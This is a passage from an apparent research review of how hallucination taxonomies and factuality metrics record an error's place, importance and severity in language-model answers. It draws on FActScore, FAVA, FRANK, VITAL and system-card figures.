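Min and colleagues also sorted some errors by type, but only to find out why PerplexityAI's biographies scored lower than expected for a system that could search the web. They took a random sample of 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported:

| Category | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word, such as a date, number or name | 10 | 33.3% |
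| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim in a less direct way | 3 | 10.0% |
| The problem is clear only from the whole page | 7 | 23.3% |
| Subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
| Annotation mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
| Irrelevant to the person | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 | 3.3% |

The taxonomy sorts errors mainly by how much of Wikipedia someone has to read to find them. The first category includes a wrong date for the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship and a baseball award given as "Pitcher of the Year" instead of "Pitcher of the Week".

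One of the examples is clearly backgrounded. PerplexityAI wrote that an actress had appeared in successful films such as *Zero*, but *Zero* was a commercial failure. The negated sentence, "She has not appeared in successful films such as *Zero*", would still convey that *Zero* was a success. This error is in the second category, which also includes an error in a main point, the false claim that James II was the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave. The sample is also too small to give reliable shares. It covers a single system from 2023, and three of the 30 claims turned out not to be errors.

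### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

Newer taxonomies have more types but follow similar principles. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes hallucination taxonomies for defining every category by the relationship between the output and a reference, and leaving out the reader. This is also why they don't record where an error sits. Moving a false claim from a main clause into an aside does not change how it relates to the facts, so its label stays the same.

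*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists 14 types from earlier research, many of which overlap. Its example of a temporal error is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won the prize, so the claim would be false with any year. It could equally be classed as a factual error, which is a separate type on the list.

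In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish 11 types of hallucination, four of them for factual errors. A wrong year could be a "factual recall error", meaning an incorrect single fact, or a "factual inference error", which includes confusion between time periods. *HalluPeer* (2026), a taxonomy of errors in scientific peer reviews, puts a wrong year under numbers, although it also has a category for temporal errors. Its three levels go down to types as specific as "Citation Year Substitution", but even that label does not show whether the year was the reviewer's main point or part of a passing reference.

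The category that comes closest to describing an error's place is in Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They collected 68 questions about scientific papers, together with a language model's answers, and had scientists comment on the answers to questions about their own papers. From the comments they derived 20 error patterns in seven categories:

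- incorrect answers;
- hallucinations, such as made-up citations;
- incomplete answers;
- misunderstood questions;
- poor synthesis of several papers;
- formatting problems;
- system failures.

One pattern under incorrect answers is "High-level concepts correct but details wrong". Eight of ten other scientists who later evaluated answers about their own papers noticed such errors without prompting. This pattern is not the same as backgrounding either, because the wrong detail can be what the user asked for. In one example, the user asked about specific test results, and the answer gave differences of up to 16% where the paper had a range of 1% to 14%.

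Severity is another imperfect substitute for an error's place. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about a collection of documents on TikTok litigation in the summer of 2025. They rated the errors on an existing three-point scale, on which "mild" means questionable, superficial details added to otherwise correct information. Half of the errors were moderate and 14% were alarming, which leaves about 36% as mild.

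This 36% does not measure the backgrounded share, because a false detail must be superficial to be rated "mild". A serious falsehood in a relative clause would get a higher rating. A single annotator also made all the ratings, so there is no measure of agreement. The taxonomy's error types were of little use here, since almost every error was classed as "miscellaneous". Many were unsupported descriptions of the documents, such as the claim that an article was "written for a general audience".

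### When the main answer is right

Some datasets give a whole answer one label, and their makers have made opposite choices about how to label an answer that is right on the main point but wrong on a detail.

Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, label an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual error, including a wrong date or attribution beside a correct main answer. Their annotators then mark only the wrong part. If a partly inaccurate answer does not otherwise count as a hallucination, annotators for *HalluScore* (2026) instead label it "no hallucination" and write out the wrong part separately.

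The answer about who discovered penicillin would therefore be labeled hallucinated in the first dataset and probably not in the second. Both datasets record the wrong words, but the proportion of hallucinated answers would reflect the three errors only in the first. A large difference between two published hallucination rates could be due partly to this rule.

Bekhouche and colleagues' data would be a useful starting point for measuring where errors sit. They include 2,419 wrong spans from 1,789 hallucinated Arabic answers, along with the questions and verified reference answers. A researcher could compare each span with the reference answer to tell whether the error was central or peripheral, but would have to reread the sentence containing the span to tell whether the error was backgrounded.

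### Which types can be backgrounded

The table below sorts the main categories by where their errors can occur. "Always central" means the error always concerns something the user needs for the answer. "Always backgrounded" would mean the false claim is never the main point of its sentence. "Either" means the false claim can be the main point or in the background. The examples are made up.

| Category | Place | As the main point | In the background |
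|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate (FRANK), relation (FAVA) | Either | "Fleming hid his finding." | "Fleming, who hid his finding, worked in London." |
| Entity (FRANK, FAVA) | Either | "Florey discovered penicillin." | "Florey, who discovered penicillin, worked at Oxford." |
| Circumstance (FRANK), number (*HalluPeer*) | Either | "He published in 1931", in reply to "When?" | "Fleming, who published in 1931, worked in London." |
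| Coreference (FRANK) | Either | "He discovered penicillin", after a sentence about Florey | "Chain, his colleague at Oxford, read the article", after a sentence about Fleming |
| Discourse link (FRANK) | Either | "Fleming published after Florey had started work." | "Fleming, who published after Florey had started work, lived in London." |
| Sentence (FAVA) | Either | "Fleming never published the finding." | "Fleming regretted that he had never published the finding." |
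| Invented (FAVA) | Either | "Fleming founded the Paddington Mould Society." | "Fleming's Paddington Mould Society met every week." |
| Not in the article (FRANK), unverifiable (FAVA) | Either | "Fleming disliked his bench." | "Fleming, who disliked his bench, worked in London." |
| Subjective (FAVA, FActScore) | Either | "Fleming was the greatest scientist of his time." | "Fleming, the greatest scientist of his time, worked in London." |
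| Contradicted by Wikipedia (FActScore) | Either | "Fleming won the Nobel Prize in 1944." | "Fleming, who won the Nobel Prize in 1944, worked in London." |
| Details wrong (expert schema) | Either | "The difference was 16%", in reply to a question about its size | "The test, which found a difference of 16%, took a week." |
| Missed main point (expert schema) | Always central | An answer to "Who discovered penicillin?" that names nobody | None, because the claim is missing |

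No category is always backgrounded, because a writer can put almost any false statement into a relative clause, or turn an aside into its own sentence, without changing the type of error. This does not apply to a missed main point, which is an omission and leaves no false claim to locate. The table excludes ungrammatical sentences, formatting problems and system failures because they need not convey a claim.

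Invented things are a special case because sentences often presuppose that they exist. FAVA's example is "Messi is known for his famous airplane kick." The negated version, "Messi is not known for his famous airplane kick", still suggests that he has one. The original sentence therefore presupposes that the kick exists, which is false, and its main point, that Messi is known for the kick, is false too. A single label on the sentence covers both errors, and assigning it to only the presupposition or only the main point would be arbitrary.

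### How well annotators agree

A new label is useful only if annotators apply it consistently. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

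Agreement is very high when annotators only have to judge a whole answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, reports kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 for this task. It is lower for individual errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), expert annotators reached 0.73 in a process that included checking errors a language model had suggested. The full comparison looks like this:

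| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Whether an answer contains a hallucination | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* | Individual errors, with suggestions from a model | Kappa 0.73 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Whether a sentence is factual | Kappa 0.58 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | The type of error, where all three annotators found the sentence non-factual | Kappa 0.39 |
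| Mishra and colleagues | Whether a sentence contains an error | 75.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | The exact type of error | 60.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a planted error fits its intended type and other criteria | 80.56% |

The studies used different texts and annotators, so the rows are not directly comparable. Mishra and colleagues describe their figures as kappa scores but report them as percentages, so it is unclear whether the figures are corrected for chance. The figure from Xu and colleagues is relatively high, but their annotators only had to confirm a type, not choose one. The safest comparisons are within a study, and in both FRANK and FAVA, annotators agreed less on the type of error than on whether there was one.

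In the expert schema study, people with different backgrounds also classified the same answer differently. In the answer to a question about the testing of a set of microphones, the scientist noted a chronological error, while the model developer noted only a lack of detail. Both descriptions fit, since an answer that leaves out the first test is incomplete and misleading about the order of events.

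Some of the annotator disagreement in FRANK is relevant to backgrounded errors. When two annotators found a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had found no error at all 69.7% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that someone who has just read the article can easily connect "they" with the right people without noticing that the summary never mentions them. A pronoun presupposes that the reader knows who it refers to, so annotators may overlook other false presuppositions in the same way. If so, labeling the place of each recorded error would miss these errors, because nobody would have recorded them.

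Adding a label for place to an existing taxonomy would also make full agreement less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose two annotators agree on the exact type of error in 60.3% of cases, as in FAVA, and on its place in 80% of cases regardless of type. They would agree on both in about 48% of cases. If they recorded only whether there was an error and where it was, they would agree on both in about 60%. A study meant only to measure the backgrounded share should therefore leave out the type.

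The 80% may be too high for untrained people. In Syrett and Koev's experiment with fixed replies, participants aimed 73.9% of the "No" replies at the main clause. Two participants chosen at random would have picked the same target about 61% of the time if all the sentences were equally clear, and somewhat more often if some were clearer than others. Trained annotators with written tests and an "unclear" option should do better, but no one appears to have measured their agreement on chatbot answers.

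Majority votes can also help. In FRANK, the majority label from three crowd workers agreed with an expert's label at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.58 among the workers.

### Do taxonomies need to record place?

These taxonomies were designed for goals other than recording an error's place, and their types are sensible for those goals. Mishra and colleagues wanted a system that finds and corrects errors, and the correction from 1929 to 1928 is the same wherever the year appears. They chose their types because these need different amounts of checking. One good source is often enough to correct a wrong name, but showing that something doesn't exist can take several. Pagnoni and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of error automatic metrics miss.

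But where an error sits can also affect how it should be corrected. Correcting the presupposition in the penicillin answer means removing the claim of regret as well as the word "never". A program that corrects only the smallest wrong phrase would remove "never" but keep the regret, so the new sentence would still be unsupported.

An error's place in a sentence could also affect whether a detector finds it. To train FAVA, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 correct passages. They kept the six error types roughly equal in number but did not control where in a sentence the errors went. Xu and colleagues also used a language model to insert errors, both for training and to build their test set. If such models mostly change main clauses, a detector trained on their errors could learn to overlook asides, and a test set made the same way would not reveal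 the problem. Checking whether this happens would require a record of where the errors are.

### One additional label

To find the backgrounded share, annotators need only add one label to each false claim: main point, backgrounded or unclear. They can choose the label by negating the sentence and by trying a plain "No" in reply, as described earlier. The next table shows the labels for the penicillin answer and for its version rewritten in short sentences.

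| Error | FAVA type in both versions | New label, original answer | New label, short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming returned in 1929 | Entity | Backgrounded | Main point |
| Florey's team was at Cambridge | Entity | Backgrounded | Main point |
| Fleming never published | Sentence | Backgrounded | Main point |

Only the new label distinguishes the two versions.

Earlier studies have added a second kind of label. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* has separate labels for an error's type, scope and severity. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) is an even closer precedent. Its annotators examined sentences that people or programs had rewritten in simpler language. They recorded whether the new version inserted, deleted or substituted information, and whether each significant change preserved the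 main idea. In one set of news articles rewritten by professionals, 31.3% of the sentences contained a significant insertion, and about two-thirds of these preserved the main idea.

Devaraj and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, and report 0.639 for deletions, 0.425 for insertions and only 0.200 for substitutions. The figure for substitutions may be low because they are rare, since at least two of the three annotators chose the same label in 95% of cases. A study of backgrounded errors should likewise report both alpha and the percentage of cases in which most annotators agree, especially if one label is much more common than the others.

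However, "preserves the main idea" would not be a good replacement for the new label, because deleting even a short modifier can change the main idea. In one of Devaraj and colleagues' examples, deleting "in the Modified Version" turns a rule about modified documents into a rule about all documents.

Annotators should label each false claim as a main point or backgrounded, rather than labeling the wrong words or the whole sentence. One sentence can contain both kinds of false claim, as the one about Messi's kick does. Annotators could add the label to datasets that already mark the wrong words, such as FAVA's, without searching for the errors again. For FRANK they would first have to find the wrong words in each sentence, and for Min and colleagues' claims they would have to find the sentence each claim came from.

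## Error rates and error shares in central and peripheral claims

The existing taxonomies don't show how many errors are backgrounded, but published averages are enough to estimate a related quantity, the share of unsupported claims that were peripheral (not needed to answer the user's question). The averages come from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, in which Wanner and colleagues had a language model label the claims in thousands of answers by their importance to the question.

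The error rate of peripheral claims is the fraction of them that are wrong, while the peripheral share of errors is the fraction of wrong claims that are peripheral. The two are easy to confuse, and one can be low while the other is high.

### How a rate and a share can disagree

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims, of which 20 are central and 80 are peripheral. Six of the central claims are wrong, an error rate of 30%, and 12 of the peripheral claims are wrong, an error rate of 15%. A central claim is therefore twice as likely to be wrong as a peripheral one. But 12 of the 18 errors, or 67%, are in peripheral claims, because the answers contain four times as many peripheral claims as central ones.

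In general, if $p$ is the proportion of claims that are peripheral, $e_p$ the error rate of peripheral claims and $e_c$ the error rate of central claims, then

$$\text{peripheral share} = \frac{p\,e_p}{p\,e_p + (1-p)\,e_c}$$

The peripheral share of errors is the number of peripheral errors divided by the total number of errors. In the example, peripheral errors make up $0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.12$ of all claims and central errors make up $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so the peripheral share is $0.12 / 0.18 = 2/3$.

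Peripheral errors are the majority unless $e_c$ is more than $p/(1-p)$ times as high as $e_p$. With 80 peripheral claims for every 20 central ones, central errors outnumber peripheral errors only if central claims are wrong more than four times as often as peripheral claims.

The share can also change when neither rate does. If the model writes longer answers, with 160 peripheral claims instead of 80 and the same two error rates, it makes 24 peripheral errors and still six central ones. The peripheral share of errors rises from 67% to 80%. The overall error rate falls from 18% to 16.7%, although the answers contain 30 errors instead of 18.

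*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found a real case of this kind when it examined what AI systems report about earlier work on a research question. Three of the systems described 18% to 24% of a certain group of papers as near matches for the question when the papers were only related to it. That rate stayed in the same range as close papers became rarer, but the overstatements made up a growing share of the systems' claims. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of these errors appeared in answers that also acknowledged the question was still open. A reader who only wanted to know whether the question was open could have got a correct answer along with a false description of a paper.

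### Falsifying the most important claim

Wanner and colleagues used a test set called VitalErrors to show that existing metrics are insensitive to errors in key information. Its 6,733 queries come from six older datasets. Of the queries, 3,000 have a single answer, like "Who is the author of *The Great Gatsby*?", and 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered each query in a paragraph. It then produced two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important information and one that falsified it.

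One query asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The original answer calls him a leader of the Apache. One altered version omits that sentence, and the other replaces "Apache" with "Sioux".

GPT-4o also split the answers into claims and labeled each one: "vital" if it directly addresses the query, "okay" if it is useful but not essential, and "less important" if it is background. It was instructed to ignore whether a claim was true. This is necessary because a wrong answer to the question is still a central claim, and giving it a lower label for being wrong would have counted the most serious errors as peripheral.

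The new metrics, called VITAL, use only the vital claims. The simplest is

$$\text{VITAL}_{\text{Prec.}} = \frac{\text{number of supported vital claims}}{\text{number of vital claims}}$$

Another metric records whether an answer has at least one unsupported vital claim. These are the results for queries with a single answer:

| Measure | Unaltered | Key information omitted | Key information falsified |
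|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (all claims) | 82.58% | 82.75% | 76.63% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.81% | 72.22% | 48.73% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.03% | 42.17% | 89.53% |

Falsifying the key claim lowers FActScore by only six points, because it is one of about 22 claims. Precision on vital claims falls by 24 points. It stays above zero because GPT-4o was told to change only one sentence. The answer that calls Geronimo a Sioux leader, for example, later contradicts itself by correctly placing him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

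Omitting the key information hardly changes either kind of precision, and FActScore rises slightly. This is unavoidable for a metric that scores only the claims an answer contains.

The metric in the last row flags almost 90% of the answers with a falsified key claim, but it also flags 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those unaltered answers probably contain real errors in vital claims, and in others the source may not have covered the claim, so the metric is better for comparing groups of answers than for deciding which individual answers to reject.

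Focusing on vital claims helps much less for open-ended queries. Falsifying the key information lowers FActScore from 83.62% to 78.84% and precision on vital claims from 82.69% to 75.40%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per open-ended answer as vital, compared with about four for single-answer queries. Wanner and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements.

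### The peripheral share in unaltered answers

Wanner and colleagues don't report what share of the unsupported claims is peripheral, but their averages give an estimate. An unaltered answer to a single-answer query contains 22.36 claims on average, of which 17.42%, or about 3.90, are unsupported. Of the 4.31 vital claims, 27.19%, or about 1.17, are unsupported. That leaves about 2.72 of the 3.90 unsupported claims as "okay" or "less important", which together count as peripheral here.

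The same calculation for open-ended queries gives the second column:

| Calculated from the published averages | Single-answer | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral share of all claims | 81% | 61% |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 3.90 | 4.76 |
| Unsupported vital claims per answer | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Unsupported rate, vital claims | 27% | 17% |
| Unsupported rate, peripheral claims | 15% | 16% |
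| Peripheral share of unsupported claims | 70% | 59% |

In answers to single-answer queries, vital claims were nearly twice as likely as peripheral ones to be unsupported, but about 70% of the unsupported claims were peripheral. In answers to open-ended queries, vital and peripheral claims were almost equally likely to be unsupported, so peripheral claims made up about the same share of unsupported claims as of all claims.

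One possible reason vital claims have a higher error rate is that the user chooses the question but the model chooses what else to mention, and it may tend to mention well-known facts. Another is that splitting answers into claims produces trivially true ones, which lower the peripheral error rate. When GPT-4o answered a query about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the 22 claims included that it is a song and that Whitney Houston is a singer, both labeled "less important".

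The falsified answers offer a rough check on the arithmetic, because most of the additional unsupported claims should be vital if the labels are sensible. For single-answer queries, the calculated number of unsupported claims rises by 1.31 per answer, of which 1.21 are vital. Even after falsification, 54% of all unsupported claims in these answers are peripheral. For open-ended queries, about a third of the additional unsupported claims are peripheral, which is another sign that the labels are less meaningful there.

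### How reliable the 70% is

The calculation multiplies averages, which is exact only if the number of claims in an answer is unrelated to the share of them that fail. Suppose one answer has two vital claims, both wrong, and another has eight, all correct. The average number of vital claims is five and the average error rate is 50%, which suggests 2.5 errors per answer, but the true average is one. Real answers probably vary less than this, but the published averages don't show by how much. For vital claims to account for half of the 3.90 unsupported claims, about 45% of vital claims would have to be unsupported, rather than 27%.

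A more serious problem is that unsupported claims aren't necessarily false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims in Google's AI search summaries against the sources the summaries cited. It found 9,449 claims inconsistent with the sources, but only 2,609 of these (28%) directly conflicted with them. The rest were ambiguous or missing from the sources.

If the sources tend to omit side details, more of the unsupported peripheral claims than of the unsupported vital ones will be true. Suppose every unsupported vital claim is false but only half of the unsupported peripheral claims are. The peripheral share of false claims would then be 54%. If only 28% of the unsupported peripheral claims were false, it would be 39%. The 28% case is a harsh assumption, since it applies the Google figure only to peripheral claims. Still, the 70% peripheral share of unsupported claims can't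 be read directly as a share of false claims.

Repeated claims cause a similar uncertainty. The list for "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" contains one claim that the track came out in 1987 and another that it came out as the lead single from the album *Whitney* in 1987. If the year were wrong, one mistake would count as two peripheral errors. Vital claims can repeat each other too. The falsified version of the answer credits the song to Diane Warren and David Foster, and four of its claims were labeled "vital": one for each name, one that the duo wrote the song, and one that they wrote it for Houston.

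The published figures suggest that this happens often. If each of 4.31 vital claims had an independent 27% chance of being unsupported, about three-quarters of answers would contain at least one unsupported vital claim. Only 45% do, and those answers have about 2.6 each. Differences in question difficulty would also produce this clustering, but repetition probably accounts for part of it. If half of the unsupported peripheral claims were repeats and none of the vital ones were, removing the repeats would lower the peripheral share to 54%. If only half of the remaining unsupported peripheral claims were false, the share would fall to 37%. Peripheral claims would therefore still be the majority after either correction alone, but not after both.

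The importance labels are also uncertain because they come from a single model and depend on what else is in the answer. For example, the claim about the song's 1987 release is labeled "less important" in the complete answer but "okay" in the version without the songwriters' names, presumably because nothing more relevant is left.

The grouping of the "okay" claims makes an even bigger difference. They provide useful information, and some people would call them central. If they had the same unsupported rate as the "less important" claims, moving them to the central group would reduce the peripheral share from 70% to about 40% for single-answer queries, and from 59% to about 21% for open-ended ones. These figures are rough because the published averages don't include separate rates for the two labels.

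Neither the 70% nor the 59% figure estimates the backgrounded share, because peripheral claims are not always backgrounded. For example, "The song reached the top of the charts worldwide" is peripheral to the question of who wrote the song, but it could easily be the main point of its sentence. GPT-4o also assigned the labels from a list of claims, without seeing the original sentences.

### Weighting claims by importance

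If central errors matter more, it is natural to give them more weight, an idea that predates language models. According to Wanner and colleagues, Ellen Voorhees introduced "nuggets" in 2003 to evaluate question-answering systems. A nugget is a small piece of information that a good answer should contain, and assessors label each one "vital" or "okay". Later work replaced the two labels with finer grades based on how many assessors considered a nugget important.

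Unlike claims, which come from the answer being tested, nuggets come from source documents. An assessor, or now often a language model, writes them before looking at any answer. The usual score is recall, the fraction of nuggets that the answer contains.

This makes nuggets good at detecting omissions. When GPT-4o removed the key information from answers to single-answer queries, recall of vital nuggets fell from 52.44% to 27.45%, while precision barely changed. But a false statement that doesn't correspond to any nugget doesn't affect the score. A list of nuggets for "Who discovered penicillin?" would include Fleming's name and perhaps the year 1928, but probably not the location of Florey's team, so the first penicillin answer would lose no points for "Cambridge".

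Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, apply importance to precision instead. Their system is named for the way it checks claims: several copies of a language model, playing roles such as critic or scientist, debate each claim and then vote. The importance weights come from a separate procedure. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the same question, and a program splits their answers into claims and merges those with the same meaning. A claim that all three models mention gets a weight of 4, one that two models mention gets 3, and one that a single model mentions gets 2. Ning and colleagues picture this as a pyramid, with the few claims that every model mentions at the top. The weighted precision of an answer is

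$$\text{Prec}_w = \frac{\text{total weight of the true claims}}{\text{total weight of all claims}}$$

A false claim, however, is unlikely to be in the pyramid, because one of the three models would have to make the same mistake. Ning and colleagues don't state the weight of a claim missing from all three models' outputs, but continuing the sequence would give it 1.

In the paper's example, someone asks which ethnic minority in China has the largest population and what is distinctive about its culture. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as over 18 million instead of over 19 million. The other wrongly names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has four claims, one of them false, so ordinary precision is 75% for both.

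Suppose all three models mention the true claims about the Zhuang and none mentions the wrong population or anything about the Han. The first answer then scores 12/13, or 92%. The second still scores 75%, because all of its claims have a weight of 1. The ranking is right, but the false claim that the Han are the largest minority counts no more than a remark about their origins. If claims outside the pyramid had a weight of 0, the first answer would score 100% despite its wrong population figure.

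To test the weighting, two people rated the models' answers to 50 questions. Their ratings correlated at 0.701 with a weighted score that combines precision and recall. The reported p-value of 0.036 is consistent with a correlation over nine points, one for each model, so the evidence is limited. It also doesn't show that the weights helped, which would require comparing the ratings with an unweighted score as well.

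Weighting doesn't remove the incentive to say little either. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest precision of the nine models (90.8%) but the lowest recall (24.9%), and it came last on the score that combines the two.

### What the weights hide

Giving central errors more weight in a score makes peripheral errors less visible. In the calculation for single-answer queries, peripheral claims make up 70% of the unsupported claims, so they account for about 70% of the deductions in an unweighted score. That share would fall to 54% if vital claims counted twice as much as the others, to 37% if they counted four times as much, and to zero if the metric used only vital claims.

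The two penicillin answers from the beginning each have four supported claims out of eight, so both score 50% when all claims count equally. However, the first correctly names Fleming as the discoverer and the second names Florey. If the claim about the discoverer has a weight of 4 and each of the other seven claims a weight of 1, the first answer scores 7/11, or 64%, and the second 4/11, or 36%. The weighted scores are a clear improvement because they separate the answer that gets the discoverer right from the one that gets it wrong.

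A third answer might name Fleming correctly and get all seven other claims wrong. Its weighted score would be 4/11, the same as that of the answer that credits Florey. The third answer would serve a user who only wanted the name, while the Florey answer would mislead them. A student collecting background material would prefer the Florey answer, because four of its seven peripheral claims are right. Precision on central claims alone distinguishes these two answers, but it gives 100% to both answers that name Fleming, although four of the seven other claims are unsupported in one and all seven are in the other.

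Training a model to do well on a metric that scores only vital claims could also produce answers that are right about the main question but unreliable on everything else. No one has shown that this happens, but the metric would not penalize errors in the other claims.

Any particular weight is also hard to justify. Wanner and colleagues tried a scheme in which weights decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but left it out of their main metrics because it assumes that each claim is strictly more important than the next. They consider the choice of weights an open question whose answer may depend on users' preferences and the type of query.

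### Major and minor errors

Some developers and researchers sort errors by severity instead of relevance. For prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the percentage of claims that contain a minor or major error and the percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. A language model with web access did the grading and agreed with human assessors on 75% of the claims.

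The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response. This makes it possible to estimate how many incorrect claims there were. The last two columns of the table are calculated:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per 1,000 responses | Lowest possible major share |
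|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 339 | 14% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1,120 | 20% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 627 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1,007 | 20% |

In 1,000 responses, gpt-5-thinking would make about 339 incorrect claims, and 48 of the responses would contain at least one major error. That means at least 48 major errors, or 14% of the total. There could be many more, because a response with five major errors counts only once. Hagar and colleagues found such clustering in their study of document-based queries, where the roughly 36 hallucinations came from 12 of 40 responses. The published figures are therefore compatible with a minor share anywhere between 0% and 86%, even though OpenAI's grader distinguished major from minor errors.

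From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the calculated number of incorrect claims per response fell by 70%, and the percentage of responses with a major error fell by 78%. Major errors may therefore have declined somewhat faster than minor ones, although a change in how errors cluster within responses could produce the same pattern.

Later system cards don't settle the matter. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI again reported the percentage of incorrect claims and the percentage of responses with a major error. The news site Aigazine gives these as 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If these second-hand figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking had a much lower rate of incorrect claims than in the first card but a higher rate of responses with major errors. The prompts, the grader or the length of the answers must then have changed,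 so figures from different cards aren't comparable.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. These results come from conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, so they don't represent ordinary use.

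The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Neither measure separates major from minor errors, so the card can't show whether the remaining errors are mostly minor.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a method for assessing scientific papers written by AI, reports total counts of major and minor contradictory claims, so readers can calculate what share are minor. To reduce false alarms, a second program rechecks every claim marked as contradictory, with access to the original paper's source files, code and data tables.

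But severity ratings don't measure how relevant an error is to the question. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* treats an incorrect number as major and an overly strong generalisation as minor, so getting the year of Fleming's return wrong is a major error even when the user asked only who discovered penicillin. Hagar and colleagues reserve "mild" for superficial details, so on their scale the same error could well be mild. The share of errors rated major can be compared between studies only if they define "major" in the same way, and even then it doesn't measure how many errors were in central claims.

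In medical answers, the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five incorrect. All five were close to the truth. Two gave a threshold for rapid heart rhythms as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another turned a Class IIa recommendation into Class I, a stronger one. Yet if a doctor had asked for the threshold or the strength of the recommendation, the error would have been in the central claim. Because the verifier accepted all five, small errors like these may be missing from published error counts.

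### Reporting both rates

The simplest remedy is to report separate error rates for central and peripheral claims, along with the number of claims in each group. The penicillin answer that credits Florey has one error in one central claim and three errors in seven peripheral claims. The answer that names Fleming but gets everything else wrong has no errors in one central claim and seven errors in seven peripheral claims, so the two answers no longer look alike. Readers who prefer a single weighted score can still calculate it from these figures, but they could not recover the separate rates if only the weighted score were reported.

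A short answer may have only one or two central claims, so its central error rate can jump between 0% and 100%. This is a good reason to pool the claims from many answers before calculating the rates, which also avoids the problem with products of averages. Labeling the claims takes one additional language model call per answer with Wanner and colleagues' method, which is little extra work compared with checking each claim against a source. The unreliable labels are a bigger concern, especially for open-ended queries. Publishing the results for "okay" claims separately would at least show readers how much the rates depend on where the line falls between central and peripheral claims.

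People who compare models may still want one number, and for a service that only has to supply a name or a date, the central error rate is probably the right one. Someone who relies on the whole text also needs the peripheral error rate. *Beyond Precision* takes a similar approach to recall. It first weights all reference facts equally, then repeats the evaluation with the facts weighted by importance, so readers can see how the weights change the results.

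## Evidence on position, sentence structure and type of detail

Besides the importance of claims, researchers have recorded how far into an answer an error appears, how complex its sentence is, or whether it concerns a date, a name or a place. If backgrounded errors were concentrated late in answers, in complex sentences or in particular kinds of detail, researchers could use one of these easier measurements instead of counting them directly.

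### Later claims and longer answers

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less often supported than claims near the start, for all three systems they tested. They suggested that this happens because biographies tend to open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake may lead to further mistakes.

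In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested explanations like these on GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. Factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

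The drop is only four points, but the number of errors grows much faster. If every 100 words contain 20 claims, the short biography has an average of 1.1 unsupported claims and the long one has 9.5.

To see whether errors cause more errors, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of ones (unsupported claims) and zeros (supported claims) and calculated its autocorrelation:

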